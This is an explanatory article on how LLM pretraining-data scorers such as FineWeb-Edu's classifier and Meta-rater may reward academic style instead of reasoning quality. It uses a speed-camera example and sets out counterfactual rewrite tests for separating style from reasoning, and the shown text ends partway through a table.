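# Academic style as a confound when documents are scored for reasoning quality

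## How can academic style distort a score for reasoning?

Much of the text that large language models learn from comes from the web. The web holds more pages than any developer wants to train on, and many of them consist of advertising, menus or repeated boilerplate, so developers score pages automatically and keep those with high scores. Older filters counted surface features such as punctuation and repeated lines. Many newer ones are designed to assess content, including how useful a page would be for teaching, how much expertise it takes to read, and how sound its reasoning is. A document scorer is any system that produces such a score, whether a small classifier or a large language model. Because good reasoning on the web often appears in scholarly prose, a scorer meant to measure reasoning may be responding to the style instead.

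A small example shows the problem. A city puts speed cameras on ten streets. Those streets had 90 crashes between them in the year before the cameras and 50 in the year after. Two people write about it online. The first writes:

> They put the cameras on the ten streets that had just had an awful year. An awful year is partly bad luck, so the next one was always going to look better, with or without cameras. You could tell whether the cameras did anything by finding streets that had the same kind of year but got no cameras, and seeing how far their crashes dropped.

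The second writes:

> Automated speed enforcement represents a well-established countermeasure in the road-safety literature, as Smith (2016) and Jones (2019) demonstrate. Longitudinal comparison of pre- and post-installation collision frequencies across ten treated sites reveals a 44% reduction. This finding confirms the causal efficacy of camera deployment in mitigating collision risk.

Smith, Jones and the city are invented. The casual argument is sound. Suppose each street averages five crashes a year over the long run, and the city picked these ten because they had just had about nine each. Even without cameras, the expected total for the following year is about 50, which is what happened. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The comparison streets show how large a fall to expect without cameras. If crashes there also fell from 90 to 50, there is no reason to credit the cameras;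 if they fell only to 70, the cameras plausibly prevented about 20 crashes. The scholarly argument uses technical terms correctly, but its inference is still unsound because it attributes the drop to the cameras without accounting for how the city chose the sites.

The two texts differ in register and in reasoning. Academic register is the style typical of scholarship, with formal and technical vocabulary, impersonal phrasing, dense noun phrases, hedges and citations. Reasoning quality is how well a text's premises and evidence support its conclusions, whatever its wording. A true conclusion can rest on bad reasoning, so even if the cameras work, the second text fails to show it. Difficulty is also separate from reasoning quality, since a page can take a physics degree to understand and still be badly reasoned. Some scholarly features, especially citations, can provide evidence as well as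 tone, so register and reasoning cannot always be cleanly separated. They can be in the camera example, where a scorer for reasoning should rank the casual text higher.

### From a rubric to a decision about a page

Running a large language model over billions of pages costs too much, so developers use one to train a cheaper classifier. They write a rubric, which gives the criteria for each grade, and have a large model, the annotator model, grade a sample of pages against it. They then train the classifier, a much smaller model, to predict those grades from the text. Finally, they run it over the whole collection and keep only the pages that score at or above a set threshold.

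A well-documented case is FineWeb-Edu, a training dataset from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes open models and data. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started with 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, graded 460,000 randomly sampled pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, writing a justification of up to 100 words before each total. The team then used an existing embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Without changing that model, they fitted a linear regression to predict the grades from those numbers, using 410,000 pages for fitting and 50,000 for checking. They classed a page as educational if its predicted grade rounded to 3 or more, and dropped the rest. This removed 92% of the data, according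 to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the team's online account of the project, and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

The rubric is additive, so a page collects points one at a time. The team tried several formats and found that this one worked best, since the annotator can consider each criterion in turn instead of picking a single category. The five points are as follows.

1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even if advertising surrounds it.
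2. It touches on matters relevant to education, though perhaps superficially, or in a disorganized and incoherent way.
3. It suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula, coherently if not completely, like an introductory textbook section.
4. It is highly useful for teaching at a level no higher than grade school, in a clear and consistent style, with little irrelevant material.
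5. It is outstanding for teaching at that level, with detailed reasoning, an easy style, thorough insight and no complex content.

Reasoning counts only toward the fifth point on FineWeb-Edu's scale, and the usual cutoff is three. A page can therefore enter the dataset with no argument in it, and a list of the planets with a sentence on each might score well. The casual camera text would probably earn a point or two. That score would be fair, because the text is not school material, but it would not measure the text's logic.

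Penedo and colleagues foresaw one form of the style problem, that the annotator might favour highly technical pages such as abstracts on the preprint server arXiv, so they told it to concentrate on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. Hugging Face adds that the threshold of 3 still let some high-level pages through. The team also tried higher thresholds, which improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but worsened results on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense.

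The instruction limits the level of the subject more than the style of writing. A page on photosynthesis for eleven-year-olds can be formal or chatty. Even so, one of the team's own checks suggests that the selected data lean towards scholarly writing. Penedo and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and measured their perplexity on text from other sources, where lower perplexity means better prediction. On arXiv papers, perplexity fell from 32.3 with FineWeb to 23.4 with FineWeb-Edu. On a broad sample of Reddit it rose from 23.8 to 29.9, and on two samples of tweets it roughly doubled.

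These figures do not show that the classifier responds to register, because the filter also changed the mix of topics, with more history, health and teaching and less business, entertainment and travel. Writing style varies by topic, so separating the effect of register from that of topic requires pages that differ only in register.

The classifier's reported accuracy doesn't show whether academic style distorts its scores. With a threshold of 3, it reached an F1 score of 82% on the held-out pages. F1 combines the share of kept pages that deserved to be kept with the share of deserving pages that were kept. But the team treated Llama 3's grades as the correct answers, so the 82% measures how closely the classifier matches Llama 3. If Llama 3 adds half a point for formal vocabulary, a classifier that does the same appears more accurate.

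### Rubrics that name reasoning

An obvious remedy is to rate reasoning directly. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a method for combining many quality scores into one, introduced separate ratings for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct graded the sample pages, and a 149-million-parameter classifier learned to predict each rating.

Their reasoning scale also adds up to 5. A page earns the first point for a single causal relationship or a simple logical judgment, and the second for a basic argument with superficial analysis. The third point requires several reasoning steps and interrelated arguments, and the fourth requires multi-layered reasoning that weighs variables or options. The fifth requires multi-dimensional, interdisciplinary reasoning, and the prompt gives complex mathematical models and optimization algorithms as examples.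 Each point requires more complexity than the one before. No criterion requires the annotator to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, or to withhold a point for a fallacy. The closest is a remark under the first point that such a page may present a viewpoint without supporting evidence.

Either camera text could therefore score higher. A careful grader would find more steps in the casual one, which deals with site selection, chance, and the design of a better comparison. A grader looking for signs of complexity could prefer the scholarly one, because "longitudinal comparison" and "causal efficacy" name a sophisticated procedure and conclusion. The rubric gives graders no reason to mark the scholarly text down for lacking a control group.

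The reasoning prompt also tells the annotator to ignore the text's language, its length, and placeholders that hide private data. The prompt for professionalism, which rates how much expertise a reader needs, also excludes writing style, grammar, spelling and punctuation. The reasoning prompt doesn't exclude these, though doing so is at least as important there.

Zhuang and colleagues print a sample text for each grade, and the samples for the higher grades are hard to reconcile with the criteria. The grade 3 sample announces comedy and dance shows at a new venue in Hull, the grade 4 sample is a news report on a student who died while train hopping, and the grade 5 sample reviews a jazz saxophonist's debut album. The review is fluent and full of names and specialist terms, which it uses to describe and praise the album. These are excerpts, so the reasoning may come later in the texts, and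 six examples are too few to establish an error rate. But they show that a text with little visible argument can get a high reasoning grade. The project's two checks would not have caught this, because neither of them involved human judgments of reasoning. Zhuang and colleagues chose their annotator from seven candidate models because its grades agreed best with GPT-4's on 1,000 texts. The small reasoning classifier then reached an F1 of about 90% against the annotator's grades.

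A rubric can come much closer to reasoning quality than this. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, a two-trillion-token English corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, divided document quality into nine scales, most of them running from 0 to 3. Three of them matter here:

- Writing covers spelling, grammar, punctuation and polish.
- Logicality gives 0 to a text with contradictions, unclear causality, fallacies or unsupported claims, and 3 to one whose claims have good support and explicit connections.
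- Reasoning gives 1 to a text that attempts reasoning but makes noticeable errors or draws conclusions its premises do not support, and 3 to rigorous reasoning without fallacies.

Applied as written, the logicality and reasoning scales both rate the casual camera text above the scholarly one, regardless of how the writing scale rates them. A fourth scale, for knowledge, favors academic style because its description of grade 2 includes "professional terminology", a feature of that style, along with conceptual understanding.

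Separate scales help only if the grader keeps them separate. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced CuraWeb's training grades for 500,000 documents, scoring all nine dimensions of each document in one response. Li and colleagues present the correlations between scales across the annotated corpus as a sign of high independence, but the figures only partly support this. Logicality correlates more strongly with writing (0.66) than with reasoning (0.56), even though the logicality and reasoning scales both mention fallacies. A correlation of 0.66 means that either score accounts for about 44% of the variation in the other. Reasoning correlates at 0.69 with knowledge and at 0.42 with writing. These correlations alone can't show whether people who write carefully on the web also argue carefully, or whether a general impression of quality spills over from one scale to the next, which psychologists call a halo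 effect.

How a developer combines the scales also matters. Li and colleagues criticize an earlier method, SampleMix, for adding presentation and content scores together, which tends to keep verbose text with flawed logic and discard insightful technical text with small defects of presentation. Their own procedure first removes pages that fall below a minimum for writing, coherence, completeness or safety, then computes a content value by adding the grades for knowledge, education, practical helpfulness and reasoning. This avoids rewarding polish twice, but a page can still offset a 0 for reasoning with a 2 for knowledge, which it may owe partly to its terminology. As the method section describes them, neither the filter nor the sum uses the logicality grade, although the paper's introduction mentions logic as part of writing quality.

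Other schemes use even more criteria. DataMan (Peng et al., 2025) has 14 quality criteria and 15 domain-specific prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo as the grader. A longer list makes it easier to score reasoning separately from style, but a halo effect from style can also distort more of the scores.

In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) labelled 122 million documents from the public websites of German academic institutions. They used propella-1, an annotation model that assigns 18 properties, including reasoning indicators, educational value, technical content and audience level. *propella-1* (2026) defines reasoning indicators as the presence and quality of logical reasoning, analysis and explanatory content. A page at the "analytical" level has multi-step arguments, considers several perspectives or variables, and draws conclusions from evidence; "research analysis" is among the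 examples. A page at the "explanatory" level makes clear how or why something works, as a good tutorial does. Reasoning can be present without being good, as in the scholarly camera text, which also looks a good deal like research analysis.

Idahl and colleagues compared the German pages in their university collection with two general collections of German web pages. The model labelled 60% of the university pages as academic research, compared with 3% and 4% of the general ones, but it found reasoning indicators in only 13% of the university pages, compared with 17% and 19%. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that anything from a university scores high for reasoning. It is weaker evidence about scholarly prose itself, because university sites also include staff directories, event notices and administrative pages. Idahl and colleagues did not compare the labels with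 human judgments on this collection or calibrate the heuristic quality score that sets its default order.

### When register becomes a confound

A confound is a property that correlates with what is being measured and also affects the score independently. Academic style would do no harm if it correlated with good reasoning but didn't affect the score. If it affected the score but was unrelated to reasoning, it would add errors, but comparing the scores with expert judgments would reveal them. When style both correlates with reasoning and affects the score, the errors are hard to detect this way.

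In real collections, academic style and good reasoning plausibly do occur together, because they share causes. Training in a discipline teaches people both to handle evidence and to write like their colleagues. Editors and reviewers correct arguments and sentences in the same round. But the link is not a necessary one, as the camera texts show.

A collection with invented numbers shows how the errors hide. Take 1,000 pages, half of them in academic register and half in casual language, and sort them by the quality of their reasoning:

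| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Academic register | 400 | 100 |
| Casual language | 100 | 400 |

A scorer that responds only to register would keep every academic page and drop every casual one. It would be right about 800 pages out of 1,000, and its decisions would correlate at 0.6 with the true quality of the reasoning. A developer who tested it on a random sample would see 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for coin tosses, and might well conclude that it detects reasoning. But it would be wrong on all 200 pages where register and reasoning quality don't match, including both camera texts.

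The same point holds for scores on a continuous scale. Suppose that

score = *a* × reasoning + *b* × register + error,

where *a* is the effect of reasoning, *b* is the effect of register, and the error has no connection with either. Put reasoning and register on a standard scale, so that each varies by the same amount, and let *r* be the correlation between them in the collection. A developer who compares scores with expert ratings of reasoning and leaves register out will find a slope of *a* + *br*. With *r* at 0.6, a scorer that ignores reasoning entirely (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) produces a slope of 0.6. So does a scorer that ignores register (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0). Collecting more scores and ratings of the same kind will not separate them. Measuring register and adding it to the comparison helps, though only for the features someone thought to measure. The surest way is to break the link and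 change register while the argument stays fixed.

In the equation, *b* can also be negative. The FineWeb-Edu rubric favours an easy style and marks down complexity, so a sound argument in dense scholarly prose could lose points for its style. That would also be a distortion if someone used the grade to measure reasoning.

Academic style can affect the score at several stages. A rubric may name it, as CuraWeb's knowledge scale does. An annotator model may respond to it even when the rubric doesn't mention it, because a vague criterion leaves the grader to rely on other features. The small classifier may then strengthen the effect, since it is trained to match grades with no limit on which features of a text it uses. Formal vocabulary affects nearly every sentence of a page, while the flaw in the scholarly camera text is a missing comparison, which may be hard to detect from the numerical summary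 the classifier uses. Finally, the threshold magnifies small differences. With rounding, the FineWeb-Edu cut falls at about 2.5, so an extra 0.2 for tone takes a page from 2.4, where it would be discarded, to 2.6, where it enters the training data.

### Useful correlation and valid measurement

A scorer that responds only to academic style can still be useful. In the invented collection, half of all pages contain good reasoning, compared with 80% of the pages the scorer keeps. That might be enough for a developer who only wants a better average. Training experiments would be needed to find out whether models learn more from such a selection.

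A valid measure of reasoning has to meet a stricter standard. Its score should change when the reasoning gets better or worse and stay the same when only the register changes. Meeting this standard has practical effects even when overall accuracy is the same. Compare the register-only scorer with a second one that is also right 80% of the time but makes its mistakes at random. Each keeps 500 pages, 400 of which are well reasoned. Of the 100 sound casual pages, the register-only scorer keeps none and the second keeps about 80. Of the 100 flawed academic pages, the register-only scorer keeps all and the second keeps about 20. A language model trained on the register-only selection would get no examples of sound arguments in everyday words.

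The correlation between academic style and good reasoning also holds only under the conditions that produce it. On a forum where casual and formal posts are equally well reasoned, the register-only scorer does no better than chance. The correlation may also weaken on the wider web, because a language model can now write something like the second camera text in seconds, without disciplinary training or peer review.

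Validity matters most when the score itself is the finding, as when someone compares two collections by their share of well-reasoned pages. Idahl and colleagues note that using one annotation model for every corpus allows direct comparison but carries any systematic error into every result. An error of the same size in every corpus would leave their order unchanged, but an error caused by register would vary, because university pages and general web pages differ in register. The gap between 13% and 17% could then be larger or smaller than the real difference in reasoning, and it is impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

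## Which scholarly features are part of the reasoning?

To change a text's register without changing its argument, an editor has to know which features are part of the argument. It is easy to see that swapping "collision" for "crash" leaves the camera argument intact and that deleting the comparison streets ruins it. Citations, hedges, length, technical terms and signposts such as "first" and "therefore" are harder to classify, because each can contribute to the reasoning in one text and only make another sound scholarly.

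### Three dimensions of argument quality

Computational argumentation, the field that builds software to find and assess arguments, has a vocabulary for sorting these features. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories of good argument from Aristotle onward and grouped their standards under three headings:

- Logical quality, or cogency, concerns premises and conclusion. The premises should be acceptable (rational to believe), relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient, meaning that together they make it rational to draw the conclusion.
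- Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is success in persuading an audience. It covers the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a style appropriate to the issue, and the arrangement of the material.
- Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is what the argument contributes to settling the issue. Among other things, the author should rebut the objections that one could anticipate, a standard called global sufficiency.

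A later survey, *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), calls this the most commonly adopted taxonomy in the field. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same three headings when language models compare pairs of arguments.

Reasoning quality is closest to cogency, especially its relevance and sufficiency components. Acceptability is less closely related because it concerns whether the premises deserve belief, before any inference is made from them. A rebuttal is part of the reasoning when the objection it answers would otherwise undercut the conclusion, as regression to the mean would in the camera example. Most of academic register belongs to rhetoric, under credibility, clarity and appropriateness.

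The headings overlap in practice. Three experts scored 304 posts from debate websites on a scale of 1 to 3 for every standard. Their scores for cogency correlated at 0.81 with effectiveness, as expected, since good arguments help to persuade. The correlations with clarity (0.41) and appropriateness (0.32) were much weaker, so the experts did not simply reward polish. But they did not share a precise idea of cogency. The two who agreed most reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

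### Citations

A citation can make a premise more acceptable because someone who doubts a crash count, for example, can look it up. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, list three purposes of citations: supporting the author's assertions, pointing readers to earlier work, and giving credit. Giving credit matters to scholars but doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows.

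A citation supports an argument only if the source exists, contains the claim, and has good grounds for it, and if the claim matters to the conclusion. Readers can judge only whether the claim matters to the conclusion from the document itself.

Readers could once safely assume that a cited work existed. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched more than 17,000 papers from three language-processing conferences for references to works that do not exist. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and they treat these figures as lower bounds. Expert readers often miss these references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five people had reviewed each paper.

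A reference can point to a real source that doesn't support the claim. Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations in the medical literature against their sources. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. In one case, the works cited for a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome never mentioned the condition. Still, about five in six quotations were accurate, so a reference in a medical journal is decent evidence that support exists. There is little reason to expect the same rate on web pages, which mostly have no editors or reviewers.

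The scholarly camera text fails on relevance. It cites Smith and Jones for the statement that speed cameras are a well-established countermeasure, which could be true even if these ten cameras did nothing. Citations of this kind work as rhetoric. *Ten simple rules for responsible referencing* describes citing famous names as an appeal to authority and citing long lists of papers to make a subject look well studied. It also points out that an author can cite the same three papers as evidence that a field is well studied or as the only exceptions to its neglect. F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that reference numbers may be only "the trappings of credibility", in a passage quoted at the start of *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*.

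### Hedges

A hedge changes what a conclusion claims, and therefore how much support it needs. Evidence that makes a claim 70% likely is enough to justify "probably" but not "certainly". Hedging is therefore partly a matter of logic, though it is also a habit of academic prose.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They had planned to include added hedges among their harmless changes of style, but dropped them because a hedge changes how firmly the writer commits to the claim. They count removing a hedge as overclaiming. Changing "results suggest M may reduce noise" to "M reduces noise" adds no words and no falsehood, but the new sentence needs stronger evidence. They also distinguish how firmly a writer commits to a claim, which "may" limits, from how many situations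 the claim covers, which "on these ten streets" limits, since an argument can get either wrong.

Other hedges are padding. "It could perhaps be argued that cameras may help" commits the writer to about the same claim as "cameras may help", and the extra words only make the sentence less clear.

Hedging also gives writers an easy way to make an argument look sound, because almost any evidence is enough to support a weak enough conclusion. "Cameras may, in some circumstances, have some influence on some collisions" is very well supported but almost uninformative. It would get full marks under a rubric that scores only support, but a rubric that scores how well the writer's confidence matches the evidence would penalize excessive caution as well as excessive certainty.

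### Length

Extra length improves an argument when it supplies a premise the conclusion needs or answers an objection, but not when it only repeats earlier points. Everyday arguments rarely answer objections. Of the 304 debate posts, 231 got the lowest mark for global sufficiency, which Wachsmuth and colleagues attribute to how few posts contained any rebuttal.

Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, later trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' scores from the text, testing each model on a topic it had not seen. Always guessing the average score gave an error of 0.45 points for overall quality. Using only measures of length, such as counts of words, sentences and paragraphs, cut the error to 0.36, the lowest for any feature type. Using links and automatically detected premises, which were meant to capture evidence, reduced it only to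 0.42.

Wachsmuth and Werner accept that quality may take some words, but they see a length bias in the experts' scores and say it puts the validity of those scores in question. The scores may instead reflect that longer posts on a debate site often contain more argument, and word counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Capping length doesn't solve the problem either. Wachsmuth and Werner note that an earlier dataset limited arguments to 36 words, which avoided length bias but also prevented deeper reasoning. A better test would add words without adding premises, though human annotators can still disagree about whether an elaboration changes the claim.

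### Technical terms and signposts

A technical term is part of the reasoning when it distinguishes two things that everyday words blur. Epidemiologists distinguish incidence, the number of new cases in a period, from prevalence, the number of people who have a disease at a given time. A drug that keeps patients alive longer without curing them raises prevalence but does not change incidence. If a plain-language rewrite says only that the disease "became more common" after the drug was introduced, readers may conclude that the drug spreads it. That rewrite has damaged the argument, although a longer plain version could have preserved it.

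"Longitudinal comparison of pre- and post-installation collision frequencies", on the other hand, means a before-and-after comparison of crashes. The technical wording makes no distinction that the plain wording loses. It is less clear, but it may make the document seem more credible.

Jargon may make a bad explanation look complete. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One of their questions was why some candy gives off light when crushed. A circular answer did little more than restate that crushing the candy can produce light. Another version added colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves but still didn't explain the process. Across several such topics, adding jargon to circular answers raised satisfaction ratings by about 0.7 points. When the explanation already set out every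 step from cause to effect, adding jargon made no detectable difference, and replacing plain words with jargon lowered satisfaction by about 0.4 points.

Cruz and Lombrozo found that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers cannot have been learning anything from the terms. The effect shrank when participants had to answer a follow-up question or write an explanation themselves. An editor can run a similar test by replacing a term with its definition and checking whether this adds a step to the argument.

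Signposts such as "however" and "it follows that" are part of a document's arrangement. They show readers which statements are supposed to support which, so a weak step is easier to find, but adding "therefore" cannot make a conclusion follow. In Wachsmuth and Werner's experiment, enumeration phrases and opening words predicted overall quality no better than guessing the average. Signposts can still change an argument that was ambiguous without them. If a paragraph leaves it unclear which fact is the reason for which conclusion, adding "because" specifies the link, which can make the argument stronger or weaker. CuraWeb's logicality scale rewards both support and explicit connections, so its score combines reasoning with signposting.

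Impersonal phrasing is usually just style, but it can leave out a premise. The phrase "ten treated sites" omits who chose the streets and why. The casual camera text mentions that the streets "had just had an awful year", and its whole argument depends on that fact.

### Do scholarly conventions deserve credit of their own?

The strongest case for rewarding academic style is that its conventions exist to make reasoning checkable. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing-education research, puts checking claims first among the purposes of references. Hedges show how confident the writer is, defined terms clarify what would count as a counterexample, and signposts show the steps of the argument. These conventions make mistakes easier to find, which gives writers a reason to avoid them. A document scorer that sees only the text can't repeat the observations or open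 the sources, so a writer's openness to checking may be some of the best evidence it has. On this view, a scorer that gives scholarly prose extra credit is partly right.

There is some evidence that style correlates with quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the complexity of scientific writing by sentence length and syllables per word. Among preprints posted since 2023 with no sign of help from a language model, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among preprints that did show signs of such help, the relationship reversed. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

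This evidence has limits. Publication is a rough measure of merit, reviewers may themselves favour complex prose, and software that detects a language model's help makes mistakes. But the reversal counts against treating complexity as part of good reasoning, because if it were, it should have helped papers whether or not a language model was used to write them. A more likely explanation is that complex prose used to signal effort and expertise, and lost that value when it became easy to produce. Citations could lose their value in the same way. *Testing Our Foundations* found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026.

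The objection is still right that checkability is a virtue. Whether a scorer should reward it depends on what the score is supposed to measure, and Chen and colleagues offer a definition that makes this precise. Let *y*\*(*x*, *c*) be the correct verdict on a text *x* under a criterion *c*. An edit *T* preserves what the criterion measures if

*y*\*(*T*(*x*), *c*) = *y*\*(*x*, *c*)

for all the texts under study. When the criterion is reasoning quality, an edit that meets this condition is a style-only edit. An edit that makes the argument better or worse, and so should change the verdict, is a reasoning edit. Because *c* is part of the definition, no edit is style-only in itself. Chen and colleagues' example is rewriting a sentence in a different register, which leaves the correct verdict alone if the criterion is whether the claim fits its evidence, but changes it if the criterion is tone.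 The size of the edit is no guide. Changing "some" to "all" takes one word and can ruin an argument, while a rewritten paragraph can leave it intact.

Removing a reference should therefore lower the score under a rubric for citing evidence, but not under a rubric for soundness, which asks whether the conclusion follows from the premises as stated. Cogency in Wachsmuth and colleagues' full sense lies between the two because it includes acceptability, so losing a reference matters if readers have no other reason to believe the premise. Developers need to choose among these standards before they call a scorer biased. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024), which surveys 83 papers, lists the diversity of quality notions among the things that often make assessment unreliable.

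A developer can write a rubric that rewards checkable sources and answered objections without rewarding academic register. A forum post with a link to the city's crash data is at least as easy to check as a formal paragraph with a name and a year in brackets. Among the debate posts, the only one to get top marks for answering objections was a defence of bottled water. Its author replied to the complaint about plastic waste, but gave two bare web addresses as sources and made slips such as "compostable waters bottle".

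### Taking a sound scholarly argument apart

Neither of the earlier camera texts has citations, hedges and a comparison group together. This version has all three, again with invented sources:

> Sites chosen because they had many recent collisions tend to improve whether or not they are treated (Smith, 2016). Collisions at ten camera sites fell from 90 to 50, while collisions at ten untreated sites with equally bad records the year before fell from 90 to 70 (City Roads Department, 2024). The difference suggests the cameras may have prevented about 20 collisions.

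If we first delete the two citations, the premises, the conclusion and the connection between them stay the same, so a correct score for reasoning should not change. Readers lose a way to check the premises, which matters more for one premise than the other. They can work out for themselves why an unusually bad year tends to precede a better one, but not how many crashes the untreated streets had.

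Deleting the hedges next changes the last sentence to "The cameras prevented 20 collisions." The score should now fall, because crash counts vary by chance. If crashes occur independently, the variance of a yearly count is about equal to its expected value, and the standard deviation of the difference between 70 and 50 is about √(70 + 50), or 11. A 95% confidence interval for the number of crashes prevented runs from roughly −1 to 41, so the data point to a benefit but do not quite rule out no benefit. The words "suggests", "may have" and "approximately" conveyed this uncertainty, and the flat statement omits it. The hedges overlap, however, so deleting only "may have" should hardly change a correct score, because "suggests" would still express the doubt.

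Finally, if we delete the comparison group, readers can no longer derive the figure of 20 from the text. The only evidence left is the fall from 90 to 50, and the opening sentence now gives them a reason to distrust it. The reasoning score should drop to near the bottom of the scale.

Under other criteria, the same three deletions call for different changes:

| Deletion, in order | Reasoning quality | Citation of sources | Academic tone |
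|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Hedges | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Comparison group | Falls furthest | No change | Little change |

Putting the citations and hedges back would restore most of the scholarly tone. The hedges would help the reasoning slightly, since "may have prevented" needs less support than "prevented". But the text would still have no evidence that separates the effect of the cameras from regression to the mean, so a correct reasoning score would stay low.

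## How can rewriting a text separate style from reasoning?

A tester can decide which features of a text belong to its argument, have an editor change the register while keeping those features the same, and check whether the score changes. Comparing existing casual and scholarly pages doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the pages also differ in topic, author and quality of reasoning.

In the invented collection of 1,000 pages, 80% of the academic pages but only 20% of the casual ones were sound. If a scorer ignored style and gave every sound page a 4 and every flawed page a 1, the academic pages would average 3.4 and the casual pages 1.6, so its scores would appear to reward academic style. Comparing only pages on the same topic would remove one difference between the groups but leave the others.

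Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, dealt with the same problem in reward models, which score a language model's responses and so guide its training. Applied to register, the quantity that is easy to compute is

E[score | scholarly] − E[score | casual],

where E means the average, so this is the gap between two groups of different texts. The quantity that answers the question is

E[score(scholarly version) − score(casual version)],

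where both versions contain the same argument. The choice matters in practice. When Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models, comparing natural texts gave much larger apparent effects of length and complexity than comparing rewritten ones. They suggest that reward models' supposed preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of the natural comparison.

### The test step by step

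A basic version of the test has five steps.

1. Choose texts like those the scorer will handle in use, including some with bad reasoning.
2. Rewrite each text in the other register. The instructions should list what may change, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, and what may not, such as claims, evidence and meaningful hedges.
3. Check that the content survived, before looking at any scores.
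4. Score the two versions separately, with the same scorer, rubric and settings.
5. Subtract one score from the other within each pair, then average the differences.

Subtracting one version's score from the other's removes the effects of topic and author, because both versions share them. Rewriting casual pages in a scholarly style shows how many points casual writers lose for their style, and the reverse shows how many academic writers gain from theirs. Reber and colleagues warn that the two results can differ substantially, so a developer who worries about discarding good forum posts should rewrite forum posts in a scholarly style.

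Another way to get matched versions is to write all of them from the same notes. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, used this method to measure how boldly machine-learning papers present their results. An abstract's wording isn't enough to measure this, because strong results justify strong words. They had one language model extract the methods, experiments and results from each paper. A model then wrote new abstracts from that material as 30 different personas, from a sleep-deprived doctoral student to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. To set up a scale of boldness, they kept each new abstract within 15 words of the original's length and had GPT-4o pick the abstract with the stronger claims from each pair. GPT-4o picked the most cautious persona's abstracts over the real ones in 14% of comparisons, and the most assertive persona's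 in 94%.

A model writes every persona's version, so the versions differ less in polish than a human original and its rewrite do. But the personas would not suit a test of reasoning scores. Bolder claims need stronger evidence, so a correct score should fall when an abstract becomes bolder and its evidence stays the same. Qiu and colleagues also collected 420 judgments from 42 people, who chose the abstract with the stronger claims. For a test of reasoning scores, people would instead need to check that both versions make the same claims.

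### Invariance and sensitivity

The average difference shows how far scores move, but a developer who filters pages may care more about whether verdicts change. A verdict can be a grade or a decision to keep a page. Chen and colleagues summarize a scorer's behaviour with two rates. Let *J*(*x*) be the scorer's verdict on a text *x*, and *T*(*x*) the same text after an edit. Invariance is

*S* = P[*J*(*T*(*x*)) = *J*(*x*)] for style-only edits,

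and sensitivity is

*R* = P[*J*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *J*(*x*)] for reasoning edits,

where P is the probability over the texts and edits in the test. If a scorer keeps its verdict after 90 of 100 register rewrites, *S* is 0.9. If it changes its verdict after 30 of 100 edits that break the argument, *R* is 0.3. A perfect scorer would have 1 for both.

A scorer can reach perfect invariance (*S* = 1) without reading the text, by giving every page a 3, but its sensitivity is then zero (*R* = 0). A scorer that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse, *R* = 1 and *S* = 0. Both scorers are useless, and averaging the two rates gives each of them 0.5. Chen and colleagues also prove that every combination of *S* and *R* is possible, so knowing how often a scorer's verdict survives style-only edits doesn't tell us how it reacts to a broken argument.

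*R* is also hard to interpret without *S*. A scorer that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of edit changes its verdict equally often after each, so its *R* equals 1 − *S*. If it changes its verdict after 40% of both, for example, its *R* is 0.4 and its *S* is 0.6. *R* is therefore evidence that a scorer responds to reasoning only if it is clearly higher than 1 − *S*. Chen and colleagues never report *R* without *S*, and they treat a judge's sensitivity as uninterpretable if its invariance falls below a minimum set in advance. *R* also counts changes in the wrong direction, such as a higher grade for a worse argument, so testers should record the direction too.

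### Crossing register with reasoning

A tester can measure both effects at once by preparing four versions of each argument. The scores here are invented.

| Reasoning | Register | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
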